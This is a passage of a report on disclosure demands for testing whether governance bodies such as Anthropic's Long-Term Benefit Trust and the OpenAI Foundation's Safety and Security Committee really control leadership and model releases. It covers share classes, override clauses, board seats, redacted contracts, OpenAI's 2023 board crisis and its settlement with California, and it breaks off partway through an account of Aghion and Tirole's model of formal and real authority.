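# Disclosure demands for verifying the authority of AI company governance bodies

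## What the governance bodies claim to control, and what makes a claim checkable

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems claim that someone other than the chief executive can stop them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points to a trust. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, points to a nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. These are governance bodies, meaning trusts, nonprofit boards or board committees that a company says have power over its leadership or safety decisions.

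A disclosure demand asks a company for the documents and facts that would let outsiders test claims about what its governance bodies control. Without those disclosures, outsiders have little evidence to use. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is hard to know how well a company governs itself because companies are "not required to make very much public".

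### Directors, shareholders and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary US corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who runs the business. Anthropic described this structure in the 2023 post that introduced its trust, and concluded that the main mechanisms of accountability push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

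Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic has conceded that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the public. The status therefore protects a board that chooses caution but does little to push a board to choose it.

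Companies can also separate voting power from financial stakes by issuing several classes of share. Anthropic has gone further than most. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes five classes.

| Class | Main holders | What the holders vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
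| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

After the share sale, each founder holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But the single Class F share gives the seven founders a joint majority on general matters. A claim that "the shareholders" or "the trust" control Anthropic therefore needs to specify which class of share and which decisions it refers to.

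### Who the bodies are

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The design calls for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's legal form as the company's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a stated aim instead of for named beneficiaries. The company picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trust can now elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors through the Class T share. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October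 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has held 26% of the equity and the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to change its safety procedures or even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, but the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's. Paul Christiano, who was one of Anthropic's first five trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting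 observer.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no trust or nonprofit above their boards and rely instead on internal councils or ordinary board committees. An internal council is the weakest arrangement, since the executives who convene it can usually overrule or disband it. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so all three sit inside listed companies. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen trace the original corporate structures of both xAI and Anthropic to concerns about AI safety, but a structure designed for a start-up is little evidence of who holds power inside SpaceX today.

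Meta has one body with a trust behind it, the Oversight Board, which rules on content disputes and has no role in releasing AI models. The Oversight Board (2023) publishes the trust agreement, in which Meta commits that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. This is weaker than a commitment to obey them, and readers can see the difference only because the text is public.

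### Electing directors is not deciding a release

If Anthropic's trustees came to believe that the company was about to release a dangerous model, they could not forbid the release. They also could not dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; they can only change who sits on the board. Before the launch date, they would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them, and those directors would then have to win a vote to block the release or change the chief executive. On a board of seven with three directors opposed, all four trust-elected directors would have to vote together to reach even a simple majority, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that some board decisions need more than a simple majority.

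It is also unclear whether a decision about a release would reach the board. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day ones. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a decision.

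OpenAI's arrangement gives its oversight body more direct control over model releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt that release. This is faster than replacing directors, but the committee has to know about the release in time and be willing to overrule the person who approved it.

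### OpenAI, November 2023

The clearest test of any of these arrangements lasted five days and began on Friday 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. That day, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with them and had hindered their work, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit the same day.

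Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino recounts. The threat was credible. Altman, in a message to staff on his return that OpenAI published, thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to welcome everyone if the effort to restore him failed. Late on Tuesday 21 November the company announced an agreement in principle for his return under a new board, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, three of the four directors who had removed him, lost their seats. Only Adam D'Angelo stayed, according to Fox Business' *Meet OpenAI's new board members following shakeup, Sam Altman's return*. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

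Gioino reports that safety concerns were part of the motive for the dismissal, while an outside law firm's review found a breakdown in trust and not a dispute over safety. Two members of the new board chose the firm and oversaw its review, which is a reason to read the finding with some care. The motive matters less than the outcome, because a board that could not enforce a dismissal over candour seems unlikely to have been able to enforce one over a model release.

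Formal authority is a body's right to decide under a legal document, and real authority is its actual influence over what happens. OpenAI's directors had formal authority but discovered within days that they had little real authority. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, credits the reversal of Sam Altman's firing to Microsoft, the company's investor and supplier, and to an irreplaceable workforce. Neither needed a vote on the nonprofit's board, because the employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and the company would have been worth very little without them.

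*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) finds only one earlier case of "self-appointed mission guardians" with power to override investors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the company's Israeli licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and state divestments followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors likewise "achieved the exact opposite of their mission".

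Two public defeats do not prove that such bodies always lose. The tensions at Ben & Jerry's stayed private for two decades, and a body that quietly gets its way attracts no press coverage. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet body is winning every argument in private or never raising any.

### Five conditions

A claim that a governance body can restrain a company is true only if five conditions are all met. For each condition, there is a question to ask and a kind of disclosure that would answer it.

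| Condition | What an outsider would ask | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The power is written down | Which document gives the body this power, and in what words? | Governing documents: charter, bylaws, trust agreement, committee charter, settlements with regulators |
| Others cannot cancel it at will | Who can amend, bypass or abolish the power, and by what vote? | The amendment and termination clauses, voting agreements, prompt notice of changes |
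| The body is informed in time | What must the company send the body, and how long before a decision? | The text of its information rights, with dates of actual delivery |
| Its members are free and equipped to act | Who appoints, pays and can remove the members, and what expertise and staff do they have? | A yearly account of appointments, pay, outside ties, budget and vacancies |
| The power is used and obeyed | When did the body last object, and what did the company do next? | Dated decision records |

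Companies tend to be most forthcoming about the written power, which is also the easiest condition to overrate. OpenAI's nonprofit board met that condition in full in 2023. The written power is still worth checking because public descriptions of it are often less precise than they seem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of its board, but readers could not tell which directors it was counting. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first inferred that Liddell was the fourth. After another reader corrected him, he thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and the chief executive's sister. His second reading would make the majority depend on a co-founder instead of consisting of outsiders. Anthropic could have settled the question by listing who elected each director and when.

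Informed people disagree most about how secure the power is, and partly about whether it should be secure at all. An override clause is a provision that lets others cancel, amend or bypass a body's power. Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried, speaking before the October 2026 filing, thought this made the arrangement workable, because trustees who can lose their position will push the company in their direction but will not go too far. That may well be good for investors, but it also means the trust's power stops somewhere short of what investors will tolerate, and a company that advertises the power ought to publish where it stops. The filing has changed that limit. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. At OpenAI,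 the weak point may be the settlement itself, since Fried would not be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general to have its terms changed.

In practice, a governance body first needs timely information, because it cannot object to a plan it has not heard about. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request information and to receive advance notice of certain major actions. When OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as CEO in 2023, they gave his lack of candour with the board as their whole reason.

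Whether members are free and equipped to act depends partly on money and partly on courage. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, which removes one source of pressure. OpenAI's overlapping boards leave that pressure in place. Aprill remarked of directors who serve on both that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Competence is a separate concern. By Kingston's count, the trust was down to three members before the share sale, and he thought expertise in loss of control over AI systems was less well represented among them than expertise in foreign policy or economics. After the filing, thezvi concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees might be excellent at spotting conflicts of interest and still miss a faulty safety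 test.

Whether a governance body uses its power and whether the company obeys are the hardest things to establish. Both were at issue in November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its power and the company did not obey for long. Anthropic's trust has yet to face a comparable test, as Fried acknowledged. If a body has no recorded vetoes, managers may be anticipating objections and dropping bad plans early, or the body may be approving whatever reaches it. A count of vetoes cannot distinguish between the two, so a useful record would show what the body reviewed and what changed afterwards.

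### Asking to see a power, and asking for a new one

Many proposals about AI governance ask companies to create or preserve powers. In the forum post *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, for example, a business ethics professor drafting an op-ed wanted Anthropic to keep its trust's full powers and other developers to adopt similar mechanisms. A disclosure demand instead asks a company to prove a claim it already makes. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued along these lines before the trust's terms were published, saying that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its October 2026 filing, so critics can now argue about its clauses instead of guessing at them.

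Campaigners who want stronger governance bodies still have good reasons to ask for disclosure. New powers have to come from the people who hold power now, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. Disclosure doesn't require anyone to give up votes. It is also awkward to refuse, because a company that boasts of a restraint but won't show its terms invites the suspicion that the restraint is weak. Once campaigners have read the documents, they can ask for specific changes, such as a longer notice period or a higher threshold for abolishing the body, rather than just "more accountability".

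An article on LexBlog makes a more pessimistic version of this case. It compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to government demands in February 2026, when Anthropic clashed with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic visibly resisted and OpenAI did not, although OpenAI had the more elaborate governance structure. The article attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction rather than to corporate form, and concludes that structure cannot prevent a governance failure but can make one visible. One episode is weak evidence for so general a claim. But if the claim is roughly right, visibility is most of what these bodies offer the public, and it depends entirely on what the companies disclose.

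A disclosure demand works best on a company that has made a claim about what its governance body controls. Where a developer has only an internal council, a truthful answer may be that the council advises and the chief executive decides. Disclosing this would not restrain anyone, but the company could no longer imply otherwise, and legislators or shareholders who want to create a real power would have an agreed starting point.

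## Asking for the governing documents, and reading them

A company that says a governance body can restrain it should be able to produce the documents that give the body that power. Asking for "the charter" is rarely enough. In early October 2026, outsiders could read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that every Delaware corporation files with the state, and see that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected directors. But Anthropic had not published the voting agreement that the certificate referred to, or the trust agreement. A demand should name each document separately and ask the company to confirm in writing if any of them does not exist.

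| Document | What it controls | Clauses to read first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate of incorporation (charter) | Share classes, board seats, votes per class | Who elects and removes each director; tie-breaks; how special shares convert or expire; votes needed to amend |
| Bylaws | How the board meets and decides | Vacancies, quorum, special majorities, who can change the bylaws |
| Trust agreement | The trustees' powers and duties | Selection and removal of trustees; amendment and termination; who can enforce the terms |
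| Voting, shareholder and founder agreements | Promises about how people will use their votes | Duties to elect particular people; proxies; deadlock rules; end dates |
| Committee charters | Powers of a safety or nominating committee | Membership; power to block; who can disband the committee |
| Settlements with regulators | Conditions that a state attached to a deal | Duration; enforcement; how the parties can change the terms |
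| Large financing contracts | Money that depends on performance | Revenue targets, default triggers, investor consents |

The quickest way to read these documents is to look for the easiest way to defeat the body's power. Someone trying to get around a trust might amend the trust agreement, convert its special share into an ordinary one, choose friendlier trustees or leave a board seat empty. Each of these moves is governed by a different clause, often in a different document, so a strong clause does not make up for a weak one elsewhere.

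The verbs in these documents deserve close attention because they determine how much power a body has. A body that elects a director puts that person on the board, while one that nominates a director only proposes a name. A body that must consult someone has to hear that person out, but if it needs that person's consent, that person has a veto. Press summaries use these words loosely. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, for example, existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". If the trust agreement uses the same word, the company can argue against a candidate but cannot stop the appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms, so who renews a trustee matters about as much as who can remove one.

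Readers of a trust agreement can easily overlook who is able to enforce it. Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees ignore the terms. Anthropic's is a purpose trust with no beneficiaries, so the agreement has to name someone who can sue. The 2023 version gave that right to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held enough of the equity for long enough. They seem more likely to sue trustees for neglecting the business than for being too lenient with the company.

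Governing documents change, so a demand should also cover old versions. The trust agreement behind Meta's Oversight Board is a good precedent because the public can read both its amendments and a conformed copy, which is the whole agreement with the changes worked in. One amendment replaces a numbered section with the words "Intentionally Omitted". The conformed copy shows that something was removed, and a reader who also has the earlier version can find out what it was.

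### How Anthropic's terms came out

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post that introduced the arrangement, Anthropic promised the trustees power over "a portion of our Board that will grow over time", eventually a majority. Morley and colleagues gave the lawyers' account later that year. Both described an agreement that the public could not read, so outsiders did not know how large a supermajority of shareholders was needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

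The best early criticism was based on that missing number. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust on unclear terms. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might together have held enough shares to reach the threshold for doing so. In that case, the threshold would have protected the trust from small investors but not from those with the most money at stake.

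For the next three years, the certificate of incorporation was the best evidence available. An earlier version set the last step in the trust's growth for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Published totals of Anthropic's fundraising had passed $13 billion by November 2024, and at least one reader concluded that the trust probably had its majority already. But the eight months ran from the board's determination, which outsiders could not see. Anthropic announced a majority of trust-appointed directors only in April 2026, perhaps because the board was slow to make the determination or the trustees were slow to fill the seats.

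On 7 October 2026, the forum writer loops (2026) published the fullest outside reading of the version then in force, *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred shares, the class that investors in private companies usually receive, elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected four. This helps clarify which directors Anthropic had counted in April, since it places Daniela Amodei outside the trust's group and suggests that Chris Liddell was the trust's fourth director. Loops inferred this by elimination because the announcement of Liddell's appointment had not identified who appointed him.

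loops also found an older rule that shows how a majority of seats can fall short of control. For certain matters, earlier certificates had required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director whom the preferred shareholders elected. On a board of five, three votes make 60%. On a board of seven, four votes make 57%. Either way, a bare majority of trust-elected directors would have needed one more vote or the investors' director. The list of matters was in an unpublished agreement, so nobody outside could tell whether the rule covered trivial decisions or the most important ones. The September 2026 certificate no longer contained it.

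The certificate was misleadingly reassuring on the question the critics had raised. It had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, and converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. From the 2023 descriptions, loops correctly inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement. The certificate also implied that the trust had signed the voting agreement, which might have bound it to appoint directors in a particular way.

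On 22 October the Wall Street Journal was still reporting that the trust operated under undisclosed terms. Bilanz's German article *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can block important decisions as well as fill the board. This goes beyond the power over board seats that Anthropic describes on the cover of its stock market filing. It would be accurate only if another clause gave the trust a veto.

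The filing appeared four days after that report. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits. The charter and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5, a shareholders' agreement and two charity proxies are among Exhibits 10.1 to 10.14, and the trust and founder agreements are Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. These are the first places to look for the clauses that critics had spent three years guessing about. Comparing the shareholders' agreement with the voting agreement that loops found mentioned in the certificate could also show whether the new document carries over promises that the trust made in the old one.

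Anthropic's earlier drafts are also public, and they show that the founders' control was a late addition. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first of seven drafts, from a few months before the final filing, had no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added the single Class F share. Someone who read only the final filing would see two powerful bodies and might assume that Anthropic had designed them together.

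### The founders' share and the charities' votes

The co-founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of general votes, which Anthropic cannot dilute by issuing more stock. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven directs it. So four founders who agree can decide any general shareholder vote.

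Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, their 50.1% share follows the split among Class A holders. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the founders' share also divides 60 to 40, so the Class A result decides the vote. This is a real concession to outside investors, but it only helps them when the founders are divided.

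The group will shrink over time, so the founder agreement has to specify what counts as a majority when it does. If the rule counts only continuing members, a group of three would need two votes, and those two people could direct just over half the votes in one of the world's most valuable companies. If the rule always requires four of the original seven, a group of three could never reach a majority, and the public would decide instead. A phrase such as "a majority of the co-founders" could mean either rule.

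The founders' voting power depends less than usual on their financial stakes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%. Donating shares also doesn't necessarily transfer control of their votes. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have signed irrevocable proxies, which permanently authorise someone else to vote their shares, and Rijo reports that this person is Dario Amodei.

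The chief executive holds the proxies, not the founders as a group. This usually makes little difference, since four founders can win without any Class A votes. But in a deadlock the Class A holders decide, and Amodei would vote both his own shares and the charities'. Anyone assessing his power should therefore ask how many shares the proxies cover, whether future gifts will carry the same terms, and whether the proxies end if he leaves.

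Class N shares carry no general votes. Anthropic has put about 847 million of them, roughly 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Unlike the two charities' stock, which adds to the chief executive's votes, the fund's shares add to no one's. Amazon and Google also hold Class N shares.

The founders' share has no fixed end date. It begins to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Lichtenberg says the share goes away at that point, but International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The two periods total about a year and a half. It would help to know who votes the Class F share during that time, when at most two founders remain.

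After that, the trust becomes the dominant power, though it may act more slowly. The board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once widely used this structure to make hostile takeovers harder. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The trust now depends on being able to replace a director over a disagreement. A reader should check that the clause on removing Class T directors will still allow removal for that reason once the terms are staggered.

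Class T has no expiry date, but it is not necessarily permanent. The Standard reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the share disappears or passes to someone outside the mission, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but without a trust above them. The clauses that bring this about are the override clauses, whatever heading the charter puts them under.

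### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

If thezvi's reading of the filing is right, the trust's power over the board lasts only as long as the founders and employees together tolerate it.

The founders' stock carries no vote on Class T directors, so the founders could not vote out one of the trust's directors at an ordinary shareholder meeting, even with the support of every employee and public investor. Overriding the trust would require amending the charter, or amending or ending the trust agreement.

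Circumstantial evidence suggests that such a route exists. The 2023 design contained one. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the current structure as very difficult and requiring agreement from several parties, which means that they are possible. The employees' Class E shares, which carry only a few votes and expire with the founders' share, would also make sense as a second required approval for the largest structural changes. The amendment clause in Exhibit 99.1 and the list of Class E votes in the charter should show whether the route exists.

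Two features of that clause determine how strong the trust is. One is the size of the threshold. The founders each own about 3.2% of the Class A stock, or 22.4% together. Class A carries 49.9% of general votes, so these shares give them about 11.2% of the total. With the Class F votes, they have roughly 61.3%. The table shows how much outside support the founders would need if they voted together, at three possible thresholds, assuming the threshold is a share of all general votes.

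| Hypothetical threshold | Extra votes the founders would need | Share of other Class A holders who must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 5.4% of the total | About 14% |
| 75% | 13.7% of the total | About 35% |
| 85% | 23.7% of the total | About 61% |

Investors would have called all three a "supermajority", but the first would barely constrain the founders, while the last would require most other shareholders to vote with them. A company that says it requires a supermajority without giving the threshold has therefore disclosed very little.

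The other feature is whether the clause pools the votes or counts each class separately. In a pooled count, employees' votes would affect the result only if the clause gave Class E some weight. In a separate count, the founders and employees would each have a veto over the change, and the main question would be whether Class A holders had one too. thezvi's phrasing fits a separate count in which the public has no veto. The older certificate used a count of this kind for converting Class T, but also required the trust's agreement.

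If thezvi is right, the threat to the trust has changed since 2023. Critics worried about profit-seeking investors, but the investors they suspected most now hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. The power to override the trust would instead belong to insiders who have pledged most of their wealth to charity. People who mainly fear shareholder pressure should welcome this, but it is a problem if the trust is supposed to check management. Two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, so a trust meant to restrain them would survive only with their colleagues' agreement.

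Employees are an uncertain safeguard for the trust. According to thezvi, Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, which favours early and committed staff. Rijo notes that employees who join a competitor lose these votes. People selected this way might defend the trust on principle, or they might be especially loyal to the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole workforce sided with the chief executive against the board.

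thezvi's reading is plausible, then, but a demand should not repeat it as fact without citing the clause. Its accuracy also affects how the trust's power will change over time. If an override needs Class F and Class E, it should become impossible once those shares expire, and the trust would be at its strongest when the founders have gone. If the agreement then hands the override to Class A holders, the original worry about investors comes back.

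### The seventh seat

Most summaries of the filing, including Stokel-Walker's, describe a trust that can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* instead reports that the trust elects three directors outright, other shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. It adds that nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

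Head Topics is a weak source. Its newsroom used an AI tool to compile the article from a CTV News report, and the article gives the founders 51% of the vote, while the filing gives them 50.1%. But its count has some support. thezvi, working from the filing, also singles out one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. And the filing's cover says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, a word lawyers use when there are exceptions. The consent rule is probably real. Anyone who wants to rely on it should quote it from the charter that took effect with the share sale.

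The two versions are easy to reconcile, since a director whom the trust nominates and a committee approves can still count as a Class T director. The difference matters when the board votes. Suppose a simple majority decides whether to stop a release. The trustees want the board to stop it, and the trust has filled its three undisputed seats with people who agree. The three directors elected by other shareholders want the release to go ahead.

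| Seventh director | If the trust alone fills the seat | If the committee must consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes to stop the release | 4–3, the board stops it | 4–3, the board stops it |
| Votes to let it go ahead | The trust replaces the director and wins 4–3 | 3–4, unless the committee accepts a replacement |
| Seat is empty | The trust fills it and wins 4–3 | 3–3 until the committee accepts a nominee |

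Given enough time, the trust can always get its majority under the first rule, but under the second it can count on only three votes and may not get the fourth it needs. The founders could protect a sympathetic seventh director without outvoting the trust, because the committee would only need to refuse the removal.

An empty seat is the more troubling case because the committee could prolong it by rejecting one nominee after another. Under the certificate that loops read in October, the chief executive broke ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps this rule, Dario Amodei would decide a 3–3 vote. If it does not, the motion fails, and the effect depends on the motion. A tie would block a release that needs the board's approval, but not one that management can make on its own authority, and Frazier reads the prospectus as leaving that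 possibility open.

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors on Anthropic's board, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That reduced the majority Anthropic had announced in April to three directors out of six, with the chief executive holding the tie-breaking vote. The cover of the filing describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members, which stays true while a seat is empty, even though an empty seat has no vote. A disclosure demand should cover the number of sitting directors elected by each group and the date of each vacancy.

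The Standard reports that Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on the committee by using an exemption for "controlled companies", which do not have to follow Nasdaq's rule that such committees be independent. By this account, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. If the consent rule works as Head Topics describes, that power allows a founder to sit on the committee that can refuse the trust's nominee. But one founder's membership does not prove that the founders control the committee. To establish that, a reader would need the committee's charter, the names of its members and its voting rule.

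A trust that elects three directors and has a say in a fourth has less power than one that elects a majority, and the company should make clear which kind it has. A shared seat does have advantages. If the founders, like the trustees, cannot remove the seventh director, that person owes the job to both sides and may judge a dispute more fairly than a loyalist of either would. Some investors and safety advocates might prefer this to a board that the trustees can reshape at will.

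### Contracts and redactions

Documents other than those that create a governance body can also limit it. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If directors delayed an important model for safety reasons, the company might earn less and miss a target, which would make the delay far more expensive. The clause takes no authority away from the trust or the board, but it could make the directors much less willing to use theirs.

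Outsiders cannot work out how large this pressure is because Anthropic has removed the targets from the published agreement. US securities rules let a company leave out contract details that it treats as private and considers immaterial, and the symbol "[***]" marks each gap. Chip prices and several conversion prices are also missing. Most of these omissions have obvious commercial reasons and do not matter to someone checking a governance claim.

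A demand to publish everything would be easy to refuse and would not be worth much if it succeeded. It is better to ask for an unredacted copy of every clause on appointment, removal, amendment, voting and termination, and to accept redactions elsewhere. For financing contracts, a company could say, without revealing a price, whether delaying a major release by three months would put any funding at risk, and if so, roughly how much. It is also worth asking about limits on investors. Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, which is reassuring, but it would be useful to know who can waive the cap.

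### OpenAI's memorandum with California

The most important written restraint on OpenAI is in a settlement with a regulator. When the company restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general agreed not to object if certain conditions were met, which the two sides set out in a memorandum dated 27 October. The next day, Delaware's attorney general announced the end of a parallel review. California's Department of Justice has posted the signed memorandum on its website, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's description of it.

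On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's power over every seat on the commercial board is broader than the trust's power at Anthropic, and no seventh seat is in dispute. But the two boards overlap, so voting to remove the whole commercial board would require some of the Foundation's directors to dismiss themselves. Aprill still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals. Stokel-Walker reports that those proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

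The memorandum gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the unusually strong power to halt even a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act when it decides that the company's rules are too lax, not only when management has broken them. Altman could not defend a release just by showing that the model had met the thresholds.

The chief executive or his delegate makes the first decision, so the committee can only stop a release that management has already approved. If its members are divided, absent or badly informed, the release goes ahead. A requirement of prior approval would instead hold the model back until the committee approved it. A reader of the memorandum should check whether any clause makes a release wait for the committee. The bylaws and committee charter may contain such a clause even if the memorandum does not.

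The next question is who controls the committee. It sits inside the Foundation, so the Foundation's board presumably chooses its members and could replace them. If so, directors who also serve on the commercial board might weaken the committee by replacing members, without changing its written powers. Kolter's absence from the commercial board helps, but it would help more if a document also required future chairs and the other members to stay off that board.

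Duration matters more for a settlement than for a charter, because a regulator may agree to the conditions only for a fixed period or may later release the company from them. Fried already expects that OpenAI may ask for changes. The reader should check the memorandum for an end date, for what happens if OpenAI sells shares to the public or restructures again, and for whether the parties can amend it without telling anyone. The reader should also compare it with Delaware's terms, because OpenAI would need both regulators to release it from a condition that both states imposed, but only California's if Delaware did not impose the same condition.

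Enforcement depends on the same two offices. California signed the memorandum and is the obvious party to act on a breach. Employees and members of the public who are not parties to a settlement would ordinarily have no right to sue over it. OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage over Anthropic's 2023 design, since an attorney general has no shares in the company and does not lose money when a release is delayed. But attorneys general are elected and have many other cases, and a new one might care less about this settlement than the official who negotiated it.

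The published memorandum covers only what California negotiated. A demand to OpenAI should also name the Foundation's bylaws, the commercial company's charter and bylaws, the SSC's charter, any agreements with Microsoft and other large shareholders about voting or board seats, and any letters that have since changed or interpreted the settlement. For each document, OpenAI can point to a public copy, publish it, or explain why it is withholding the document. The SSC's charter should come first, because it ought to show who can appoint and remove the committee's members.

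## Asking what information the body is entitled to receive

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's directors. But both bodies depend largely on company staff to tell them what a model can do, what went wrong in testing and when the company plans to release it. Under a demand about information rights, the company would publish what information the body is entitled to receive, how soon it must arrive, and what happens if the company refuses to provide it. The company can keep the safety reports themselves private, since some would help attackers.

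### Why an uninformed body approves what it is shown

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to decide, and an agent, such as a chief executive, recommends a project. The possible projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be a disaster for both sides. The principal and the agent investigate separately, and each learns either everything or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e.

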